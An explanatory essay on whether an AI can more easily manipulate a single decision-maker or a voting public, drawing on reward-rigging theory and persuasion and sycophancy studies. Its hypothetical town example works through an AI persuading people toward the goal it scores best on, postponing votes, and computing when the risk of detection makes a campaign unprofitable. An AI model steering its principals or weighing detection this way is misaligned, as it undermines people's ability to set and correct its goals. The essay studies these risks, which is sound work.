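# Whether a voting public is harder for an AI to steer than a single principal

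## What does it mean for an AI to steer the people it takes its values from?

An AI system needs a goal, and good goals are hard to write down in advance. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, the goal is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each course of events. The program tries to make that number as large as it can. Designers tend to start with a simple rule, watch the program find an easy way to score well that nobody wanted, and then patch the rule. Partly for this reason, many researchers now build systems that learn the reward function from people, by asking them, watching them or collecting their verdicts on what the system does.

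An AI's value source is the person, group or procedure it takes its goals from. The simplest is a single principal, one person whose wishes or instructions the AI is meant to serve. When the AI's actions affect many people, a majority vote seems fairer. A principal and voters can both change their minds, and an AI that talks to them can influence that change. Whether a voting public is harder to steer than one person is largely an empirical question, but the answer depends on what "steer" and "harder" mean.

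### Why changing minds can pay

Suppose a coastal town puts an AI in charge of its development budget and must choose between goal A, enlarging the port, and goal B, restoring the wetland beside it. The AI is good at port logistics and weak at ecology, so it can score 10 points if the town chooses A but only 4 if it chooses B. Without interference, the town would choose A with probability 0.3, and the AI could expect 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 points. If the AI can persuade people, raising the probability of A to 0.8, it can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 points, a gain of 3 without getting better at either job.

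If the town chooses A with probability p, the AI's expected score is 4 + 6p, so each extra percentage point adds 0.06. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.8 adds 3, and the AI gains overall as long as the effort takes less than 3 points off its score. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the port or the wetland is better for the town. The AI also doesn't need to like ports, since it favors A only because A is easier. The formula is the same whether the mayor decides alone or the residents vote, but the number of points the AI loses by moving p may differ.

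The example depends on two assumptions. The first is that the AI scores itself by whichever goal the town ends up choosing. An AI that judged its persuasion by the goal the town would otherwise have chosen would gain nothing from persuading, so the incentive comes from a design decision. The second is that the 10 and the 4 are on a common scale. If the wetland score were tripled to 12, the same AI would campaign for the wetland.

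*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for when a system gradually shifts its users' wishes toward its own ends while appearing to serve them. The paper presents this as a risk and does not report a case of it.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

The standard vocabulary comes from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), which studies an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. The paper's running example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and takes the answer as final. Becoming a banker yields a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor yields 1.

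Suppose the mother will certainly answer "banker", the father will certainly answer "doctor", and the child knows this. The child then chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. This process is *riggable*, meaning that the agent can push the result in a direction it prefers. Even if asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career follows, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points as a banker is more than 1 point as a doctor. It accepts a certain loss under both reward functions to end up with the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the rewards of any riggable process can be relabelled so that the agent accepts this kind of loss.

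Now say the parents always agree, and the child doesn't know on what. Asking either of them uncovers a fact that was already settled, and the process is *uninfluenceable*. Formally, the reward function R depends only on the environment μ, and the agent's history h of actions and observations serves only to show which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ.

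In an intermediate case, each parent independently answers "banker" or "doctor" with even odds, and the child doesn't know either answer in advance. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The process is *unriggable*, which means that the reward function the agent ends up with is, on average, the same under every policy. It is still influenceable, because the child's choice of whom to ask determines the outcome when the parents disagree.

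That can be harmful, even though it sounds harmless. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin flip decides which side it plays and gives it the goal of that side winning. Before the flip, the agent can press a switch that swaps the goal but not the side. The probability of ending up with the goal "white wins" is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will press the switch, because it then has to lose the game on purpose, which is much easier than winning. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse holds only if the set of possible environments is large enough.

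In the town, persuasion moves the expected mix of goals from 30/70 to 80/20, so the process is riggable. This can happen without anyone making a special mistake, and Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to explain why. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot change the contents, but an agent told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour can write the contents itself. A vote next month is like the second envelope, because even if the AI cannot touch the ballots, it can influence the people who will fill them in.

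An AI needs very little contact with people to steer them. In the forum post *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a bot earns reward by admitting users who know a password. The bot has no power over who knows the password if it can only ask for it, but if it can send any message, its best plan is to tell everyone the password and then let them in. An AI that answers residents' questions in the weeks before a vote is in much the same position, as is one that chats with a mayor who can issue new instructions the next day. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable", and the freedom to modify it is a large part of what both mayors and electorates want.

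An AI can also rig what it learns without persuading anyone. In one of the paper's simulations, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent learned to ask neither. It went straight for the banker's money, which scored 4.9 under its own 50-50 weighting of the two possible reward functions and −0.1 under the one it had avoided learning. The equivalent for a town is an AI that foresees the result of a vote and finds reasons to postpone it.

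The paper's remedy is a third envelope, holding the reward function that somebody would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. For a vote, that is the result the town would have reached without the AI. Nobody observes that result, so the AI would have to estimate it. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, also points out that an uninfluenceable agent can still harm people. If the reward function is permanently fixed as "how much the human teacher smiles", the agent can't change its goal, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. Likewise, an AI that takes its goal from a past vote can't influence that choice, but it could still harm the voters in pursuit of the goal.

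### Steering and informing

Riggability is too broad a definition of steering for a vote. If the AI truthfully tells the town that the wetland scheme would flood forty houses, and opinion swings to the port, the AI has changed the result. The mathematical definition doesn't distinguish this from changing it with a lie, yet most residents would want to know about the houses. Steering should therefore be defined more narrowly, as changing a decision in a direction the AI has chosen, by means the deciders would not endorse if they fully understood them.

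*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) draws roughly the same line. It separates rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they hold up under the listener's scrutiny, from manipulation, which bypasses the listener's capacity to reason. It also separates harm in the process from harm in the outcome, so by its account an attempt at manipulation wrongs its target even when it fails. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, offers a practical version of the endorsement test, in which influence is suspect if the model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it or would expect the person to be upset on finding out.

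An AI can steer people using only true statements. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) forbids its models from steering users toward an agenda of their own, and says that selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints can be forms of steering. Anthropic's corresponding document also rules out selective emphasis that creates a false impression, but in its example of a person whose pet has died of a preventable illness, it lets the model choose what to stress out of kindness. Every answer leaves something out, and applying any rule about emphasis requires judging what the listener would have wanted to hear.

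In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a language model argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the same model to use only accurate arguments, the share of plainly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, but it still raised belief by 4.55 points, even though about nine in ten of the theories were false. The remaining false claims may account for part of that increase, but it's hard to believe they account for all of it. The rest would come from mostly accurate statements picked to support a wrong conclusion. A fact-checker would approve most of such a conversation, but participants probably would not if they saw how the model had picked its facts.

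Whether people would endorse an influence "if they saw it whole" is a hypothetical question, so experiments can test this only indirectly. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that telling people an AI may have motives to persuade or manipulate them cut its political persuasion by about half. This may mean that half the effect depended on people not having the motive in mind, which is close to what the test is meant to detect. But a warning can also make people discount good arguments, so the figure is a loose guide at best. The test also doesn't specify whether the person before or after the change should do the endorsing, which matters a good deal if persuasion alters what someone cares about. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would let people limit such changes through their meta-preferences, which are their preferences about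 how far a system may reshape their other preferences.

Most experiments don't try to settle any of this. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative" because a change of mind in their data may come from honest arguments, tricks or both. Persuasion figures in this field show how far people's views moved, but how much of that movement was steering is usually unknown.

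### What "harder" could mean

One value source could be harder for an AI to steer than another in at least five ways: the AI may need more effort, be less likely to succeed, have less freedom to choose the direction, produce a change that fades sooner, or be more likely to be noticed. A source that is harder to steer in one of these ways may be easier to steer in another.

To steer people, an AI must be able to choose which way it moves them. In the port example, an influence that could only move people toward the wetland would be worthless to the AI, however strong it was. If true claims were much easier to argue than false ones, the facts would limit where an AI could steer people. Costello and colleagues found little sign of such an advantage on average. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when told to argue for it, and lowered belief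 by 12.1 points when told to argue against it.

Suppose the town discovers the AI's campaign with probability q and, in anger, then picks the wetland for certain. The AI's expected score becomes 8.8 − 4.8q, which still beats 5.8 as long as q is below 0.625. If the town instead switches the AI off, leaving it with a score of zero, the expected score falls below 5.8 once q passes about 0.34. So a value source that is easy to persuade may still be a poor target if it often detects campaigns and responds severely.

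A shift in public opinion that lasts only two weeks is enough to win a vote if polling day falls within them, and the result may then bind the town for years. But a mayor who can reverse the decision at any time has to stay persuaded. Persuading one mayor takes less effort than persuading many voters, though an AI can hold many conversations so easily that this may not matter much.

Even an AI's chance of success at steering people depends on which outcome is measured. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports studies in which AI models talked to British adults for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign a real petition. Compared with a control group that chatted about something neutral, the conversations raised signing by an average of 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The studies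 also measured support for the petition. Across 15 versions of the treatment in the first study, the effect on support was not correlated with the effect on signing (r = 0.05). In the second study, packing the conversation with information raised support the most and signing the least. The gains in support came mainly from people who had not backed the cause, while the gains in signatures came mainly from people who already had.

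Signing a petition takes little effort, and these participants were paid to sit through the conversation, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to elections. But in elections too, an AI can obtain a yes without changing what anyone values. In a referendum on the port, each resident votes yes or no. The AI can win without making the town love shipping, if it gets enough supporters to turn out and enough doubters to waver on the day to overcome the margin, the gap in votes between the two options. Changing what a whole public values is a far larger job, because the AI would have to shift answers to many questions in a consistent direction and keep them there while people went on talking to each other.

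The same gap exists for one person. Getting a mayor to approve a port is easier than getting a conservationist mayor to stop caring about wetlands. A fair comparison should therefore compare one decision by the mayor with one decision by the voters, or the mayor's values with the town's. Comparing the town's values with a single decision by the mayor could make the public look harder to steer even if it isn't.

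## How far can an AI move one person's opinion, and for how long?

A mayor and a voter are both people, so evidence about how one conversation can affect one person bears on both sides of the comparison. Researchers usually report a persuasion effect, which is the average difference, in percentage points, in attitude or behaviour between people someone tried to persuade and a control group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for AI models and skilled human persuaders under the same conditions. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

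### AI against expert persuaders

In the first three experiments, adults from the survey site Prolific rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes and rated the position again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to argue from facts and evidence.

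The human persuaders included three groups that ought to be hard to beat. One group was selected from 1,154 crowd workers through a four-round persuasion tournament. Another was made up of debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters also chose the policy positions that everyone argued. The third group was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

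| Persuaders | Number | Pay | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | £24 an hour, same prizes, about £8 a conversation | About three hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 |
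| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, same prizes, about £8.50 a conversation | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, same prizes, about £10 a conversation | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | | | | 13.9 |

The AI figure averages the first two experiments, so subtracting one row from another gives only a rough estimate of the gap. The researchers estimate that the AI led the uncoached debaters by 4.6 or 6.0 points, depending on how they pooled the data.

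The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more checkable claims, but their effect on opinion rose by only about a point, which could be chance. No individual human matched the AI, and the highest of the 318 estimates for single persuaders was 9.9 points.

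For a yes-or-no decision, the number of people who change sides matters more than the average shift. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. Some might have crossed the midpoint on a second rating anyway, so the 16.5-point gap between AI and human persuaders is a safer figure than the 48%.

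### Many claims, some of them false

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. That figure rests on only 13 group averages, and groups that made more claims also wrote more words, though the number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of words did. It isn't clear why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument the listener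 cares about, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

If the town forced its AI to type at human speed, the AI would lose its persuasive advantage over people, but it would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater and available at any hour.

Earlier experiments point to the same mechanism. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on 707 political positions. 42,357 British people took part, though the paper reports 76,977 participants because it counts people once for each experiment they joined. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while one told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some better-known techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction. Conversation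 was also 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

Those experiments also compared ways of building a more persuasive model. Using ten times as much computing power in the initial training was associated with an opinion shift about 1.6 points larger. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training, when developers shape how a model behaves, differed by 3.5 points in how far they moved opinion. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more candidate replies would shift a person's opinion most, and sent only that reply. This made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A town therefore can't assume that its AI is unpersuasive because the model is small.

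Combining the most effective settings moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. However, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the instruction to supply information made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but GPT models less persuasive.

The most persuasive settings were also less accurate, with about 30% of their claims rated inaccurate in fact-checking, compared with 16% on average. David Rand, a senior author of the 2025 study, suggested in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model that has to keep producing evidence runs out of good evidence and starts making things up. If he is right, the false claims result from the amount of evidence the model has to produce and add little to its persuasiveness. One test supports this explanation.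 When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive.

Listeners seem not to discount the false claims. In the 2026 experiments, participants said afterwards whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. If an AI gave the mayor ten reasons to enlarge the port and three were false, the mayor would probably still feel well informed.

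### Changing a mind and getting a signature

All of these figures are ratings on a scale, but an AI trying to steer a mayor often needs the mayor to do something, such as sign an approval. The petition studies by Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between support and signing, which suggested that ratings and actions need not go together. This is limited evidence, because the first study had only 15 conditions and its data would fit a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5.

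The evidence on how the persuasion works is more convincing. Conditions in which participants said they had learned more produced larger gains in support (r = 0.87) but not in signing (r = −0.15). Of the eight strategies compared in the second study, giving facts about the issue raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. But some strategies hardly changed support. If this carries over to a mayor, the AI's choice of argument matters a lot for changing the mayor's view of the port and much less for getting a mayor who already likes the port to sign.

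The fourth experiment in the contest with human experts also measured what people did. The researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI was instructed to explain what an individual donation achieves, so it did use information about the act of donating and its results.

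The acts in these studies were all easy, such as giving away part of an unexpected pound or leaving money with the petition's sponsor instead of switching it to another charity. Approving a port is harder because it commits public money and the mayor has to answer for it later.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted all participants. In the three attitude experiments, 2,782 people rated the same positions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations (median 10 months). Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points at the time of the conversation to 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, leaving the AI 1.5 points ahead.

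When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the conversation, the AI and the canvassers no longer had any detectable effect on how much participants gave.

The researchers preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, so it deserves a little less weight. Dropout could also have distorted the result, but people from the AI and human conditions returned at similar rates, and the AI still led after the researchers corrected for dropout. The small effect that remained after ten months suggests that some of the opinion change was real, because people who had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear would have had little reason to keep doing so for that long.

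Most of the loss probably comes early. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If an effect kept shrinking by 60% every month, only one ten-thousandth would remain after ten months, whereas the later study found about a seventh. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the effect drops steeply in the first weeks and the small remainder fades slowly.

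When someone makes a single decision soon after the conversation, it hardly matters that the effect fades later, so the AI only needs to time the conversation well. Suppose the mayor rates the port at 42 out of 100 and will approve it at anything above 50. An average shift of 12.9 points raises the rating to 54.9, and the mayor approves the port. Ten months later the rating is 43.9 and the mayor would refuse, but construction has already started.

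An AI that takes its goals from someone's current wishes, day after day, has a harder job, because the effect of one conversation would barely show by the following year and the AI would have to keep repeating it. Suppose it does so every month, each conversation adds 12.9 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next. The shift then settles at 12.9 / (1 − 0.4) = 21.5 points just after each conversation and 8.6 points just before the next. This probably overstates the shift, since people who have already moved have less room to move further and the AI would use its best arguments first. But repetition might also make a view last longer. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

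Changes in moral views might last longer than changes in policy views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people, recruited mostly through the University of Hong Kong, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8.

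The paper's title overstates these findings. The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and extreme answers tend to drift there anyway when people answer twice, though the researchers report checks that ruled out this explanation. Participants rated the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one as equally likeable and convincing. The researchers conclude from this that participants were unaware of the persuasion, but the evidence is indirect at best. A deep change in values should also have affected participants' views on how severely to punish the same wrongdoers, but those views changed much less consistently.

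*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, also found no fading after two weeks. It measured intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong. An AI trying to get a port built would gain little from making a mayor humbler unless it then supplied arguments for the port. Two weeks is a short time for testing whether a change lasts, since the large loss in the policy experiments appeared in measurements taken after one month and ten months.

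### From the average to one particular person

All the persuasion experiments on policy used paid volunteers. They had agreed to a conversation, and most gave it their attention, which is probably the hardest condition to reproduce outside a study. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck, because nobody knows how many people would sit through a dense political argument with an AI without being paid. The participants also rated policies they had no power to enact. A mayor with a budget and an election to think about might concentrate harder on the arguments, or might have decided long ago.

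The human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, could only type, and were blocked by the software from pasting in prepared text, so the experiments don't show that an AI would be more persuasive than the mayor's oldest friend talking over dinner. For steering, though, the comparison with humans matters less than the AI's own effect, which doesn't depend on how well humans do.

An average effect doesn't show how far any one person will move. An average of 13.9 points could mean that everyone moves by about 14, or that a quarter of people move by about 56 and the rest don't move at all. The experiments can't distinguish between these cases, because nobody can observe the same person at the same moment both with and without the conversation. Comparing a participant's ratings before and after doesn't solve this, because ratings also vary for many other reasons.

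Some indirect evidence suggests that people differ less than one might expect. The AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, which were defined by age, politics, psychological traits and so on. In the 2025 experiments, giving the model personal information about its listener helped only slightly. It probably would have helped more if different people needed very different arguments. But a subgroup's result is still an average, and the mayor belongs to many subgroups at once.

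Suppose individual effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 13.9 points and a standard deviation of 10, the latter chosen only for illustration. About 8% of people would then not move or would move the wrong way, and another 8% would move by 28 points or more. If an AI talked to 10,000 voters, their average shift would almost certainly be close to 14 points. With one mayor, it would have roughly a one-in-twelve chance of failing to shift the mayor's opinion in the intended direction, though it could try again the next day.

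## How exposed is a single decision-maker?

An AI that fails to persuade the mayor on Monday can try again on Tuesday, but how much this helps depends on why it failed. If the mayor was just tired, the second attempt is independent of the first, and the chance that both fail is about one in 150, compared with one in twelve for a single attempt. If the mayor is stubborn, the second attempt will probably fail too. Over months of daily contact, an AI could learn which arguments this mayor takes seriously. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, personal information about the listener helped only slightly, but the model had just one conversation in which to use it.

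When one person decides, an AI has to change only one mind, and nobody can outvote a mayor who believes something false. But a mayor knows that people want things from the office, has staff to consult, and will have to defend the port decision in public.

### When the AI also writes the briefings

Suppose the mayor wants to check the AI's claim that the port will be profitable, and asks for a traffic forecast, a list of objections and a comparison with ports elsewhere. If the AI writes all three, the mayor is still relying on a single source.

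Busy politicians have good reason to work this way. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which tests six models as political advisers on Romanian parliamentary data, is motivated by the volume of proposals and amendments that legislators must handle in limited time. An AI can also reach a leader through their staff. In November 2026 the British government said that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft of a prime minister's speech but that the speech used none of the suggestions, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026).

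In a weightier case, President Trump spent hours at a December 2025 meeting putting questions to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, according to a TIME account quoted in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026). One question was how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present said Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. US forces seized Maduro the following month, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

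That account doesn't show that the answer influenced the decision, and a human analyst could easily have given the same answer. But one correct forecast is weak grounds for trust. Suppose the mayor thinks an AI is equally likely to be always right or to guess at random on yes-or-no questions. One correct answer should then raise the mayor's belief that it is always right from 50% to only 67%.

### Flattery

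Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI may present leaders' own assumptions back to them as objective analysis. Sycophancy is researchers' term for an AI's tendency to agree with and flatter its users.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically how this can mislead even a perfectly rational user. The AI picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis, and the user treats them as a random sample of the world. Say the mayor is 60% confident that port expansions in towns like this one make money 80% of the time, and otherwise believes the figure is 40%. The AI describes five real expansions, four of them profitable, which is the mix the mayor's hypothesis predicts. The odds in favour of the hypothesis rise from 1.5 to

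1.5 × (0.8⁴ × 0.2) / (0.4⁴ × 0.6) = 8,

which is a confidence of 89%. Ten such examples would bring it to 98%. If the true figure is 40%, a random five would typically include two successes, and the mayor's confidence would fall to 18%. Every example the AI gave could be true.

In the paper's experiment, people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. The 105 who used a chatbot with its default behaviour became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first and third rounds, but individuals varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22.7 points.

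An AI that only flatters can't choose which way the mayor decides, though. If the mayor prefers the wetland, flattery reinforces that preference and makes the wetland safer. To steer, the AI would have to earn trust through flattery and then use it to persuade the mayor of something the mayor doesn't already believe. The first step seems feasible, since participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) judged a sycophantic model both more capable and more moral.

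Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both trust and changes of opinion in a study where 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. One version was told to put accuracy above agreement, two were told to flatter, and one had no special instructions. In a separate test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time and the most flattering version 8.7%. Participants still rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and gave it 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the version without special instructions. It isn't clear whether they disliked its willingness to disagree or its tone, because the instructions changed both.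 How often people changed their opinions hardly differed between versions, at about 37% of discussions overall.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 1,500 people made decisions drawn from 30 tasks, including investing, giving money away and supporting public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, yet it drew people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who had predicted the outcome, 82.3% expected the chatbot to drive participants apart. A version instructed to flatter more drew people together less, but it still didn't drive them apart. Participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests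 that ordinary chatbots already flatter about as much as people like.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. This eases the worry that AI will lock leaders into their first ideas. But it also shows that a chatbot can side with people in conversation and still move their decisions the other way. An AI with a preferred outcome could use the same friendly manner to steer a leader toward it.

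### Handing over the decision

Some users ask the AI to decide for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. Just under 1% carried at least a moderate risk of the third kind, typically because users kept asking what to do or sent a message the AI had written for them. Each type of risk was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

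Actual harm was harder to find. About 0.05% of conversations showed users adopting false beliefs, and about 0.02% showed them acting against their own values, often with regret. The researchers think the true rates are higher, since people may never notice the harm or may not return to tell the chatbot about it.

A principal who constantly consults an AI runs these small risks many times. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, so someone who had ten conversations a day would encounter it about three times a year. This estimate assumes that the mayor is a typical user. The risk rises with distress and dependence on the AI, so a healthy mayor with a competent staff should face less of it. But much of a mayor's business is closer to society and culture, where about 5% of conversations carried a moderate or severe risk of some type, than to software work, where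 the figure was below 1%.

Users rated the risky conversations more favourably than average, including those in which they had adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell when users had acted against their own values, probably because many regretted it. People choose whether to leave a rating, so these figures may not represent all users. They still make a mayor's satisfaction with an AI poor evidence that its advice is sound.

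### Are politicians harder to mislead?

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found them at least as prone to common reasoning errors as citizens. The politicians were more inclined than citizens to stick with a policy presented as the status quo and to continue with something because of what they had already invested in it. An AI could exploit both habits by getting the mayor to pay for a feasibility study and then describing the port as a project already under way.

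Experiments in 2014 with 954 Danish city councillors showed a different weakness. Some councillors read figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools, which worked out at 84% for one and 75% for the other, and had to say which school did better. Others did the same exercise with road maintenance. When the suppliers were called A and B, about three quarters of the councillors answered correctly. When one was public and the other private, accuracy depended on the councillors' views on privatisation. Between 84 and 98% of those whose views the figures supported most strongly answered correctly, compared with 38 to 61% of those whose views the figures contradicted most. A similar survey of 1,006 citizens found broadly the same pattern.

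Giving the councillors more evidence didn't help. In another experiment, when the private supplier did better, the gap between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 to 50 percentage points as the number of results rose from one to five. Most of the growth came from supporters getting better at spotting the answer they liked. This seems to conflict with the AI experiments, in which large numbers of claims moved people who disagreed. But the councillors read fixed tables, whereas an AI can answer objections as they come up. A principal with strong prior views is probably harder for an AI to steer when it argues against those views and easier when it argues for them.

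Politicians also respond to experimental treatments much as citizens do. Joshua Kertzer's 2022 review of parallel experiments on political elites and ordinary people found a significant difference in only 19 of 162 comparisons, and *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* reports that this result survives many robustness tests. The experiments may have missed real differences, especially if the elite samples were small. Still, the evidence gives little reason to think that holding high office in itself protects someone from being steered.

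### Rulers whom nobody contradicts

A leader does have advisers, but they help only if they are willing to say unwelcome things. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how rulers lose such advisers. Repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but makes losing power later even worse. The dictator then chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, which makes bad decisions more likely. Each step is rational, but together they leave the dictator in an information bubble.

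Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could make matters worse, even though software has no career to protect. Machine learning depends on feedback, and people who fear punishment give misleading feedback. The system may then show the ruler a consensus that doesn't exist and conceal divisions in society "until it is too late". Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) describes a related test by the political scientist Eddie Yang, who used 10 million posts from the Chinese network Weibo and concluded that machine learning doesn't let a government both suppress dissent and learn what its public wants.

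In these accounts the AI has no aims and misleads the ruler by accident. An AI that did have aims would benefit from the same silence. Yuval Noah Harari makes this case in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, arguing that an AI that learned to manipulate a US president could still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media. A dictator has fewer such obstacles. The argument is plausible but untested, since nobody has measured an AI's influence on an actual autocrat. It also concerns the institutions around a leader more than the number of people who decide, because the president in Harari's example is a single principal too.

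### Advisers, second opinions and records

Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, likewise says that the more powerful people are, the more they need a network that holds them to account. Bryson also recommends reading the sources a chatbot cites, because its answer may not have come from them. A mayor can assign someone to do this, or put the same question to an AI from another company. A second AI is useful only if it makes different mistakes, and it won't if it works from the first one's briefing.

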